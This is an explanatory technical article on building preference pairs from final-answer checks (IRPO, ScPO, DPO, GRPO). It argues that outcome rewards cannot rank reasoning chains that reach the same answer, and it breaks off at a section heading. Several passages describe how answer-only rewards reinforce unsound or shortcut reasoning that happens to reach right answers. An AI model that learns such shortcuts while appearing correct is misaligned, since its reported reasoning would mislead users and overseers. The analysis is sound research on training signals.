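# Why final-answer rewards cannot rank reasoning paths that reach the same answer, and what this means for building preference pairs

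## How preference pairs are built from checked answers

Large language models do better on problems that take several steps if they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Much of the training that makes models good at such problems uses chains of thought that the models themselves wrote. A model attempts each problem many times, a program marks each attempt, usually on the final answer alone, and training then makes attempts like the well-marked ones more likely. One way to use the marks is to form preference pairs, each made up of two solutions to the same problem, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

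A simple program can check a model's final answer against a reference answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a commonly used set of grade-school math word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. The reference answer is the total, 72. A model might work out that half of 48 is 24, add the two numbers, and end with the line "Final answer: 72". The program extracts the 72 from that line and compares it with the reference. The strictest checks require an exact match, but newer work is often less strict. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, uses Math-Verify, which accepts any symbolically equivalent answer, so 1/2 and 0.5 would count as the same. For computer code, the program runs unit tests instead.

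The result is an answer label, which marks the whole solution right or wrong. An outcome reward is this label written as a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The program doesn't check the chain, so a solution that reached 72 through two errors that cancel would also get a 1.

### The standard recipe

A good example is *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (IRPO), a method from Meta and New York University. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a general chat model of the time, and a set of problems with reference answers. They assumed they could check the answers but not the reasoning steps.

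At the start of each round, the current model writes N solutions to every problem. For the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, N was 30. The solutions differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Pang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for the first two rounds and 1.3 for the last two, hoping that the improved model would still make enough mistakes to learn from. The answer check then splits each problem's 30 solutions into a right list and a wrong list.

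If 18 solutions are right and 12 are wrong, there are 18 × 12 = 216 possible pairs. *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later used the full set of possible pairs as the starting point for a more selective method. IRPO keeps K = 10 pairs per problem. It pairs the first right solution with the first wrong one, the second with the second, and so on, returning to the top of any list that runs out. If only three solutions are right, each therefore appears in three or four pairs. The content of the chains doesn't affect which right solution is paired with which wrong one.

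A problem yields no pairs if its list of correct solutions or its list of incorrect solutions is empty. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct list, so that even a problem the model always failed could contribute pairs. There is no such fix for a saturated question, one the model always solves. After filtering, each round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues trained the model on these pairs, then used the new model to generate solutions for the next round.

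Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the four rounds. The fresh samples seem to matter more than the amount of data, since one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. But the gains shrink quickly, and the figures for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, point to a reason. The number of pairs there fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because for more and more questions the model produced no wrong solution.

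ARC is also a hard test of the recipe because its questions have four options. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so some of the chosen chains must have been right by luck. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the set, still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. Pang and colleagues mention this noise and conclude that the method seems robust to it, but they did not count how many chosen chains were lucky.

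### What training does with a pair

The loss function in IRPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for human judgements of chatbot replies. Behind it lies an older statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each solution y to a problem x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

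$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. A difference of 1 gives the better solution a 73% chance, and adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. Equal rewards give 50%, which is where any two right solutions stand if the answer label is the only reward.

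Before DPO, developers trained in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to the human preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the second stage has a known ideal solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each text and multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), up to a normalising constant Z(x), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

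$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big),$$

where ρ(y) is the ideal model's probability for the solution divided by the reference model's.

The constant Z(x) is hopeless to compute, as it sums over every possible text. But it depends only on the problem, and the two solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. This leaves a loss that needs no reward model at all:

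$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

Here y_w is the chosen solution (w for winner) and y_l is the rejected one (l for loser). The ratio ρ(y) = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) now has the model in training in place of the ideal one, so it measures how much more likely a solution has become in training. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to the whole text y, including both chain and answer. π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, which in IRPO is the model from the previous round. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

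At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1, the value IRPO used on GSM8K, and training makes the chosen solution e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before and the rejected one e times less likely, the bracket becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to about 0.60. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. The rewards 1 and 0 do not appear in the formula, because the answer label is used only to decide which solution is y_w.

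Because the loss depends on a difference, it can also fall while both solutions become less likely, so long as the rejected one drops faster. Pang and colleagues saw this happen on GSM8K, where plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions as training went on. Their remedy was to add a second term,

$$-\alpha \, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where |y_w| is the length of the chosen solution in tokens and α is a weight, which they set to 1. This is the ordinary loss for imitating a text, and it keeps the probability of the chosen solution from sinking.

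The term had a large effect. After one round of training on the same pairs, the model scored 73.1% with it and 61.8% without it. Training only to imitate the chosen solutions reached 65.2%, but it also made the rejected solutions more likely, presumably because they resemble the chosen ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, plain DPO barely changed the model's score (from 12.5% to 12.4%), while one round of IRPO raised it to 17.7%. It is less certain whether the falling probability of the chosen solutions explains these results. On ARC, plain DPO barely changed that probability and still gained five points. Pang and colleagues say only that the pattern may help explain the results. They also leave open whether the term is needed when the solutions come from another model.

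### A vote in place of the reference answer

IRPO needs a reference answer for every problem. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO; Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by using agreement among the samples. It builds on self-consistency, a known method for improving a trained model's answers by sampling several solutions and returning the most common answer. This works because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

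ScPO uses votes to build preference pairs during training. The model writes k solutions, and each one gets a vote count V(y), the number of samples that share its final answer. A solution with the most votes becomes the chosen one and a solution with the fewest becomes the rejected one, provided that the chosen one has at least τ votes. Suppose k is 8, and five solutions to the clips problem end in 72, two in 96 and one in 24. If τ is half the samples, or four votes, the problem qualifies, and ScPO pairs a randomly picked solution ending in 72 with the one ending in 24.

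The loss is the IRPO loss, likelihood term included, multiplied by a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}.$$

In the example, w is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The weight is small when the vote is close and zero when it is tied. On GSM8K, this weighting improved the first-round result by 2.5 points over giving every pair the same weight. If every problem has a reference answer, the weight is always 1 and ScPO reduces to IRPO.

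Two rounds of ScPO without reference answers raised Llama-3 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 41.2% to 63.9%, while IRPO with reference answers reached 64.3%. On MATH, ScPO reached 19.7% and IRPO 20.3%. The comparison slightly favors ScPO, because its second round also used several thousand new problems generated by the Llama models, while IRPO trained only on the original ones. The result is still striking for a method that uses no reference answers, and Prasad and colleagues attribute it to a correlation of about 0.8 between vote share and accuracy.

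The vote only approximates correctness, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer preference pairs. On MATH, raising the threshold from 10% to 70% of the samples widened the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected solutions from 18 to 68 percentage points, but cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to about 700. A threshold of 50% produced the best model.

### GRPO, and where pair training stands in 2026

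The main alternative to training on pairs is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It also samples a group of solutions to each problem, but it uses all of them without pairing any. Solution i, with reward r_i, gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with limits on how far one update can go. If two solutions out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. With an outcome reward, every token in a solution receives the same advantage. (Giving each step a score of its own takes another kind of scorer, a process reward model.) *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned model; the version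 now common, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it, uses the plain 1 or 0 of the answer check. GRPO also works on fresh samples from the model as it changes, whereas basic DPO works through a fixed stock of pairs. IRPO sits somewhere between the two, with a new stock each round.

Most of this work now uses GRPO and related methods. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the method that now takes most of the computing power in this kind of training, and treats DPO-style methods as a smaller branch that developers have also adapted to reasoning. The IRPO and ScPO scores are also out of date. IRPO brought a 70-billion-parameter model to 20.8% on MATH after three rounds, while *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open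 models, gives 95.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Olmo 3 is also the best-documented recent reasoning model that still trains on preference pairs, a stage that its developers note most recent reasoning models skip. They used 200,000 pairs, after ordinary fine-tuning and before a final stage of GRPO-style training. They took each chosen solution from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and each rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, without checking the answers. Some pairs therefore presumably contain two correct solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the pairs raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 57.6% to 62.7%, but lowered the score on MATH from 94.4% to 92.4%. Only about a tenth of the prompts were mathematical, so it is hard to tell how much of either change came from the way the pairs were built.

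*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that went through a DPO stage for writing, instruction following and safety. Their reasoning scores hardly changed, which is about what one would expect from pairs that did not target reasoning.

The 2024 recipe itself is now used mostly in smaller, specialised projects. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge an action in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after it. The method samples five responses per input and pairs those that reach the right verdict with those that reach the wrong one. This gave 559 pairs from 880 training examples, which were then used for standard DPO. *Q-Reflector* acknowledges that "correct verdicts do not guarantee correct explanations". *INSPIRE* (2026), which uses correct-incorrect pairs for mathematics, also requires a chosen solution to reach a minimum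 score for its reasoning, which filters out right answers with flawed working before training.

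## What a right-or-wrong label leaves undecided

An answer label depends only on the final answer, so it can't rank two solutions that share one. To put this exactly, write a solution as y = (c, a), where c is the chain and a is the final answer. An outcome reward is then some function R of the problem and the answer:

$$r(x, (c, a)) = R(x, a).$$

Two solutions (c₁, a) and (c₂, a) both get R(x, a), so under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that one beats the other is

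$$p = \sigma\big(R(x, a) - R(x, a)\big) = \sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This holds for every function R, including one that gives partial credit. Half marks for any answer close to 72 would separate some wrong answers from others, but two chains that both end in 72 would still tie. Voting has the same limit. In the clips example, the vote count ranks 96 above 24, which the answer label does not, but every solution ending in 72 gets the same count.

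A tie also has a definite effect on training. Take the formula for the ideal model behind DPO, and divide its value for one solution by its value for another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

When two chains earn equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds do not change. A chain is sound if its steps justify its answer and unsound if they don't. If a model writes an unsound chain ending in 72 twice as often as a sound one before training, the ideal trained model still does so, whatever the value of β.

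*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A base model has three right outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with 0.25 each. As the penalty for drifting from the base model shrinks towards zero, the ideal model's probabilities for the right outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before. With no penalty, as in some recent training methods, training no longer favors these proportions, because every way of dividing the probability among right outputs earns the maximum reward, including putting all of it on one. A real model usually can't match the ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that a very small penalty then pushes it towards a few right outputs. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning in those outputs is sound.

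Someone building preference pairs cannot determine from a right-or-wrong label which of two right solutions is better, which right solution to pair with which wrong one, or where the error in a wrong solution is.

### Sixteen solutions to one problem

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem, ten right and six wrong. They form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs. In 60 of these, one solution is right and the other wrong, and the label makes all 60 equally eligible. Of the other 60, 45 contain two right solutions and 15 contain two wrong ones. The standard recipe cannot use these pairs because both solutions in each have the same label.

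Suppose that four of the ten right chains are unsound, though real rates need to be measured. Each of the four can be paired with any of the six wrong solutions, so an unsound chain is the chosen one in 4 × 6 = 24 of the 60 eligible pairs, and random selection would pick such a pair 40% of the time. IRPO's fixed pairing order gives the same share, because it would make ten pairs and use each right solution once, so exactly four pairs would have an unsound chain as the chosen one.

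Some of these 24 pairs may do no harm, since the chosen chain does reach the right answer and the rejected chain's reasoning may be even worse. But a wrong solution can also be sound until a slip in the last line. If two of the six wrong solutions are like this, then a bad argument is chosen over a nearly good one in 4 × 2 = 8 of the eligible pairs.

The recipe discards all 45 pairs with two right solutions, including the 6 × 4 = 24 that pair a sound chain with an unsound one and would teach the difference directly. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this objection to plain DPO on logic problems, because it compares solutions by their final prediction, however unreliable the reasoning in between.

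DPO cannot record a tie, so adding a tied pair to the training data means labeling one of its two solutions as the chosen one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this for translation. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The paper compared training on pairs of the best and worst translations with training on the same pairs plus pairs with nearly equal scores. Adding the near-ties made the translations worse and kept the model closer to the reference model.

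Chen and colleagues avoided the loss by replacing Bradley-Terry with older statistical models that give ties a probability of their own. That helps little here, because a tie trains the model to keep the relative odds of the two solutions as they were, which is wrong if both reach the right answer but only one is sound. Solutions with the same answer label may differ widely in quality, unlike translations with almost the same score, which are close in quality as far as the metric can tell.

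GRPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use preference pairs. If ten of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The four right solutions with unsound reasoning get the same +0.77 as the six with sound reasoning. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes the same problem in training models to answer questions about audio recordings, where a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful listening.

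### Where the error lies

The two wrong answers to the clips problem both get a 0, but they could come from different mistakes. One solution might double 48 instead of halving it and end in 96, so its first step is wrong. Another might halve 48 correctly and then stop at 24 without adding April's clips, so it is correct until the end.

Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the lack of it as the main weakness of outcome rewards, which otherwise take little effort to apply at scale. The problem affects right answers as much as wrong ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats a solution as a chain of hidden states and adds up the probability of every sequence of states that fits the final result. If each state is simply good or bad, a five-step solution that ends correctly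 has four intermediate states that could be either, so 2⁴ = 16 possible histories fit the answer label. The reasoning is valid throughout in only one of them, and in the other 15 it goes wrong somewhere and then recovers.

Training on whole solutions does not resolve this. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. DPO gives every term in a solution the same weight. When the solution ending in 24 is rejected, DPO pushes down the correct halving step as hard as the premature ending, unless training on the chosen solution counteracts this.

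### What the update does to the text

Whether it does push the other way depends on the pairing. The gradient of the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \, w \, \big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big],$$

where g(y) is the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), the change in the parameters that makes solution y more likely, and w is a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to separate the pair. The upward push on the chosen text and the downward push on the rejected text have the same weight, β w.

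Suppose the two solutions begin with the same text p and then continue differently, as p followed by s_w and p followed by s_l. This is the split that Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, use to analyse such pairs. The logarithm of each solution's probability is a term for the opening plus a term for the rest. The opening's term is identical in both, so it disappears when one subtracts:

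$$g(y_w) - g(y_l) = g(s_w \mid p) - g(s_l \mid p).$$

Here g(s | p) is the same kind of gradient for a continuation s, given the problem and the opening p.

Suppose a preference pair contains a correct solution that begins "Half of 48 is 24" and then adds 48, and a wrong one that begins with the same words and stops there. The halving step cancels because both solutions share it, so training acts only on the choice between adding and stopping, which is where the mistake was. If the correct solution had instead begun by letting m stand for May's sales, nothing would cancel, and training would apply the full downward push to the correct halving step in the rejected solution. Whether training isolates the error therefore depends partly on which correct solution is in the pair, and the answer label gives no basis for choosing one.

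The cancellation covers only the text before the first difference between the two solutions. A sentence that appears in both solutions after that point follows different words in each, so its two gradients generally differ. The model uses the same weights throughout, so an update driven by the later text can still change the probability of the shared opening.

Two independently sampled solutions often differ from the first line on, so the update acts on layout, wording, length and method as well as correctness. If the chosen solution has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 300, training pushes the probability of all 200 up and of all 300 down, even if the only error was a single digit. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) describes such irrelevant differences as a credit assignment problem in the data itself.

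To reduce them, they had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revise a chat model's responses with as few changes as possible, and used each revision as the chosen response. This produced a better model than three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. One of those alternatives used fresh responses from GPT-4-turbo as the chosen ones, so the stronger model's help can't by itself explain the result. But these were general chat prompts, and the revisions were meant to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness. The share of distinct tokens that two responses have in common, a crude measure of overlap, was 43% for the revised pairs and 39% for pairs of independent samples from the same model. Independent samples evidently use much the same vocabulary, but that is little evidence of how long they stay word for word the same.

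Method is harder to separate from correctness than layout is. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured how training on one solution changes the probability of another. To a first approximation, a small update that favors solution j changes the log-probability of solution i by an amount proportional to

$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x).$$

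Positive coupling between two solutions means that their probabilities rise together. Huang and colleagues took right solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and had another language model sort them by method. Solutions that used the same method were strongly coupled, while coupling between solutions that used different methods was weak or negative. Training on one solution therefore also makes others that use its method more likely. This presumably holds when the method is a flawed shortcut that reaches right answers, though Huang and colleagues did not test unsound methods.

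Over thousands of problems, some irrelevant differences should average out, because good and bad layout appear in both right and wrong solutions. Features that correlate with right answers, such as a shortcut that often works, will not average out.

### How DPO can win by lowering the rejected solution

Training on even a well-matched pair may not make the chosen solution more likely, because many different changes in the two solutions' log-probabilities produce the same margin. The margin is the chosen solution's change since training began minus the rejected solution's change. With β at 0.1, each row below gives the same loss. An increase of 1 in log-probability makes a text about 2.7 times as likely.

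| Chosen solution, change in log-probability | Rejected solution, change in log-probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| +3 | +1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.60 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the model has become no more likely to write the chosen solution, and in the fourth it has become less likely. IRPO adds a likelihood term to prevent the fourth case.

Probabilities over all possible texts add up to 1, so if both solutions become less likely, some other text must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, they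 trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their analysis traces the effect to pairs that are too similar. They score similarity with the hidden vectors h that the network computes at each token of a solution:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k(y_w), \; \sum_{k} h_k(y_l) \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k(y_w) \Big\|^2.$$

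The first term is large when the summed vectors of the two solutions point the same way, and the second term subtracts the size of the chosen solution's own sum. A higher score predicted a larger fall in the chosen text's probability. In the refusal experiment, dropping the high-scoring pairs worked better than adding a likelihood term like IRPO's.

Pairing near-identical solutions cancels the irrelevant text and isolates the error, but DPO is also most likely to lower the probability of the chosen solution on such pairs. This displacement may matter more in mathematics than in conversation, because a problem has few right answers that could receive the lost probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO made mathematical and other reasoning worse.

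Lin and Han ran into the problem on pairs built to be close. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B with minimal edits, which gave about 4,000 pairs. Under DPO the rejected solutions became far less likely, while the chosen ones stopped gaining later in training. The model's average over six mathematics benchmarks went from 46.8% to 46.9%. They then replaced the DPO loss with one that treats the two solutions separately:

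$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

With this loss, making the rejected solution less likely does not reduce the chosen solution's term, which falls only if the chosen solution becomes more likely. On the same pairs, this loss reached 51.5%. Imitating chosen solutions alone also makes the rejected ones more likely, as Pang and colleagues saw with IRPO, because there is no negative term to offset the increased probability of the opening they share.

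Still, DPO sometimes works well with only right-or-wrong answer labels. Jiao and colleagues used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 45.5% to 53.1% on LogiQA-v2, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. The method risks suppressing the rejected solution, but this does not ruin every run.

### When every sample is right

If all 16 solutions are right, answer-based pairing can use none of the 120 pairs. In GRPO, the mean reward is then 1, so every solution's reward minus the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. Implementations typically add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) does, which makes every advantage exactly 0.

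Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general formula. If k of G solutions are right, the GRPO update for that problem, leaving aside clipping and any penalty for drifting from the reference model, is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \, \big(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where the two s̄ terms are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and the wrong solutions. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest when the group splits evenly, 0.48 for ten right out of 16, and zero when all the solutions agree. The formula also shows how little of the detail survives. All the right solutions enter as one average, sound and unsound together.

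If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G solutions in a group get the same label with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 95% success rate, that happens to 44% of groups of 16. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, an average of 44% of the problems would give no update because the solutions would be either all right or all wrong. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and never solved another 4.0%, and larger groups would not have helped with either set. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and a stronger model would solve more of the same problems every time.

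Chains that all reach the right answer can still differ in the quality of their reasoning. If six of the 16 right chains are unsound, 10 × 6 = 60 of the 120 pairs contain one sound chain and one unsound one, but neither answer-based pairing nor GRPO gets any training signal from them. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to restore a signal, including asking the model for deliberately wrong solutions and scoring the reasoning as well as the answer.

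## The case that answer checks are enough

Defenders of answer checks can accept that two solutions ending in 72 get the same score and still argue that a model trained on enough of these labels may learn to reason well. If sound reasoning reaches 72 more often than unsound reasoning, it will be more common among the chosen solutions and rarer among the rejected ones. Over thousands of pairs, the model should learn to prefer sound reasoning.

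### What many labels add up to

Suppose a model writes 100 sound chains and 100 unsound ones, and 90 of the sound chains and 30 of the unsound ones end in the right answer. (A sound chain here can still fail through a slip in its last line, or because the program misreads its answer.) In a random correct-incorrect pair, the chosen chain comes from the 120 right ones, of which 75% are sound, and the rejected chain comes from the 80 wrong ones, of which 87.5% are unsound. The probability that a sound chain is chosen over an unsound one is therefore 0.75 × 0.875, or about 66%, and the probability of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.125, or about 3%. In the remaining pairs, both chains are sound or both are unsound.

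The result depends heavily on the success rates:

| Sound chains that succeed | Unsound chains that succeed | Pairs preferring sound to unsound | Pairs preferring unsound to sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 66% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 16% | 34% |

When the rates are equal, the preference disappears. In the last row it reverses, because the unsound chains use a shortcut that works slightly more often than careful reasoning. This could easily happen on problems where guessing a pattern from small cases avoids the risk of errors in a long derivation.

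If sound chains succeed at rate α and unsound ones at rate β, the ratio of helpful to harmful pairs is

$$\frac{\alpha\,(1-\beta)}{\beta\,(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 21 in the first row. The share of sound chains cancels out, so the ratio would still be 21 if only one chain in ten were sound. Most pairs would then set one unsound chain against another, however, and 75% of the chosen chains would be unsound. The earlier example with 16 solutions also leans the right way. Six of its eight sound chains succeed and four of its eight unsound ones do, which gives 24 helpful pairs and 8 harmful ones.

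On a single problem, this can raise the share of sound chains only from 50% to 75% (90 of 120), because the ideal trained model eliminates wrong solutions without changing the relative odds of the right ones. To go further, the model has to learn something that sound chains have in common across problems, such as a habit of justifying each step. The averaging argument depends on this generalisation, and arithmetic can't show that it happens.

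### The argument applied to GRPO

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the averaging argument into a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that α is greater than β, which they call logical coherence, and justify this by the strong logical habits that models acquire in pretraining. They also assume that each group of samples contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its average reward to be close to the expected reward.

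Let p be the share of sound chains. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β, and its standard deviation σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). The expected advantages are then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If p, the probability that a chain is sound, is one half, and sound and unsound chains reach the right answer 90% and 30% of the time, their expected advantages are +0.61 and −0.61. Unsound chains are therefore penalized on average, even though those that reach the right answer are still rewarded. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily raises p.

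The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that α exceeds β. The same proof holds for any other way of dividing chains into two kinds. Wen and colleagues replace sound and unsound with long and short to explain why answers grew longer as DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, and suggest that this may also be why such models overthink easy problems. So the theorem shows that GRPO favors whatever tends to accompany right answers, which may or may not be soundness. If the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, the expected advantage of a sound chain is about −0.09. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO can reinforce bad reasoning in such cases, and suggest human feedback or solutions from another source as remedies.

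How training changes the two rates also matters. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall, which would widen the gap and speed up the improvement. The rise in α is plausible, but the fall in β is less so, because the answer reward also reinforces unsound chains that reach the right answer, and this pushes β up. If β catches up with α, the reward no longer favours sound reasoning.

### Counting only sound successes

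To test the theorem, Wen and colleagues needed a measure that ignores lucky answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled solutions reaches the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that models trained with answer rewards beat their base models at K = 1 but often fall behind them when K is large. This suggested that training only raises the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's successes at large K reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

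Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution as a success only if its answer is right and a judge also rates its chain sound. If D of G samples meet both conditions,

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

The fraction is the chance that K samples drawn from the G contain no such solution. Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. In the example with 16 solutions, ten have the right answer and six of those also have sound reasoning, so Pass@1 is 62.5% and CoT-Pass@1 is 37.5%. With four draws, Pass@4 is 99.2% and CoT-Pass@4 is 88.5%.

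The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, counting a chain as sound if any, most or all of the verdicts were positive. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

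The judge filtered out solutions such as the base model's response to a 2024 AIME problem about all rhombuses whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model incorrectly stated that the rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point of the diagonals away from the origin, but still reached the right answer, 480.

The trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, because the base model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. It may have found them easy or seen them in its training data. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training set, which contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

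They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of right answers whose chains the judge rated sound. On both easy and hard training questions, this share rose from the start and kept rising. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME improved within the first 20 training steps. These results are the best evidence for the averaging argument, because giving all right answers to a problem the same reward provides no reason for the share with sound chains to rise. Training on some problems had apparently improved the model's reasoning on others.

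But progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. GRPO gets almost no training signal from questions the model nearly always answers correctly. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

All of this depends on the judge's accuracy. If its mistakes were independent, requiring three unanimous verdicts would cut a 10% rate of wrongly approving a chain to 0.1%. But the same model gives all three verdicts, so it may well repeat its mistakes. It may also wrongly approve a trained model's chains more often because they are tidier. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, and acknowledge that they covered only mathematics and few models. Other studies have reported less encouraging results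 about the reasoning of models trained on final-answer rewards.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

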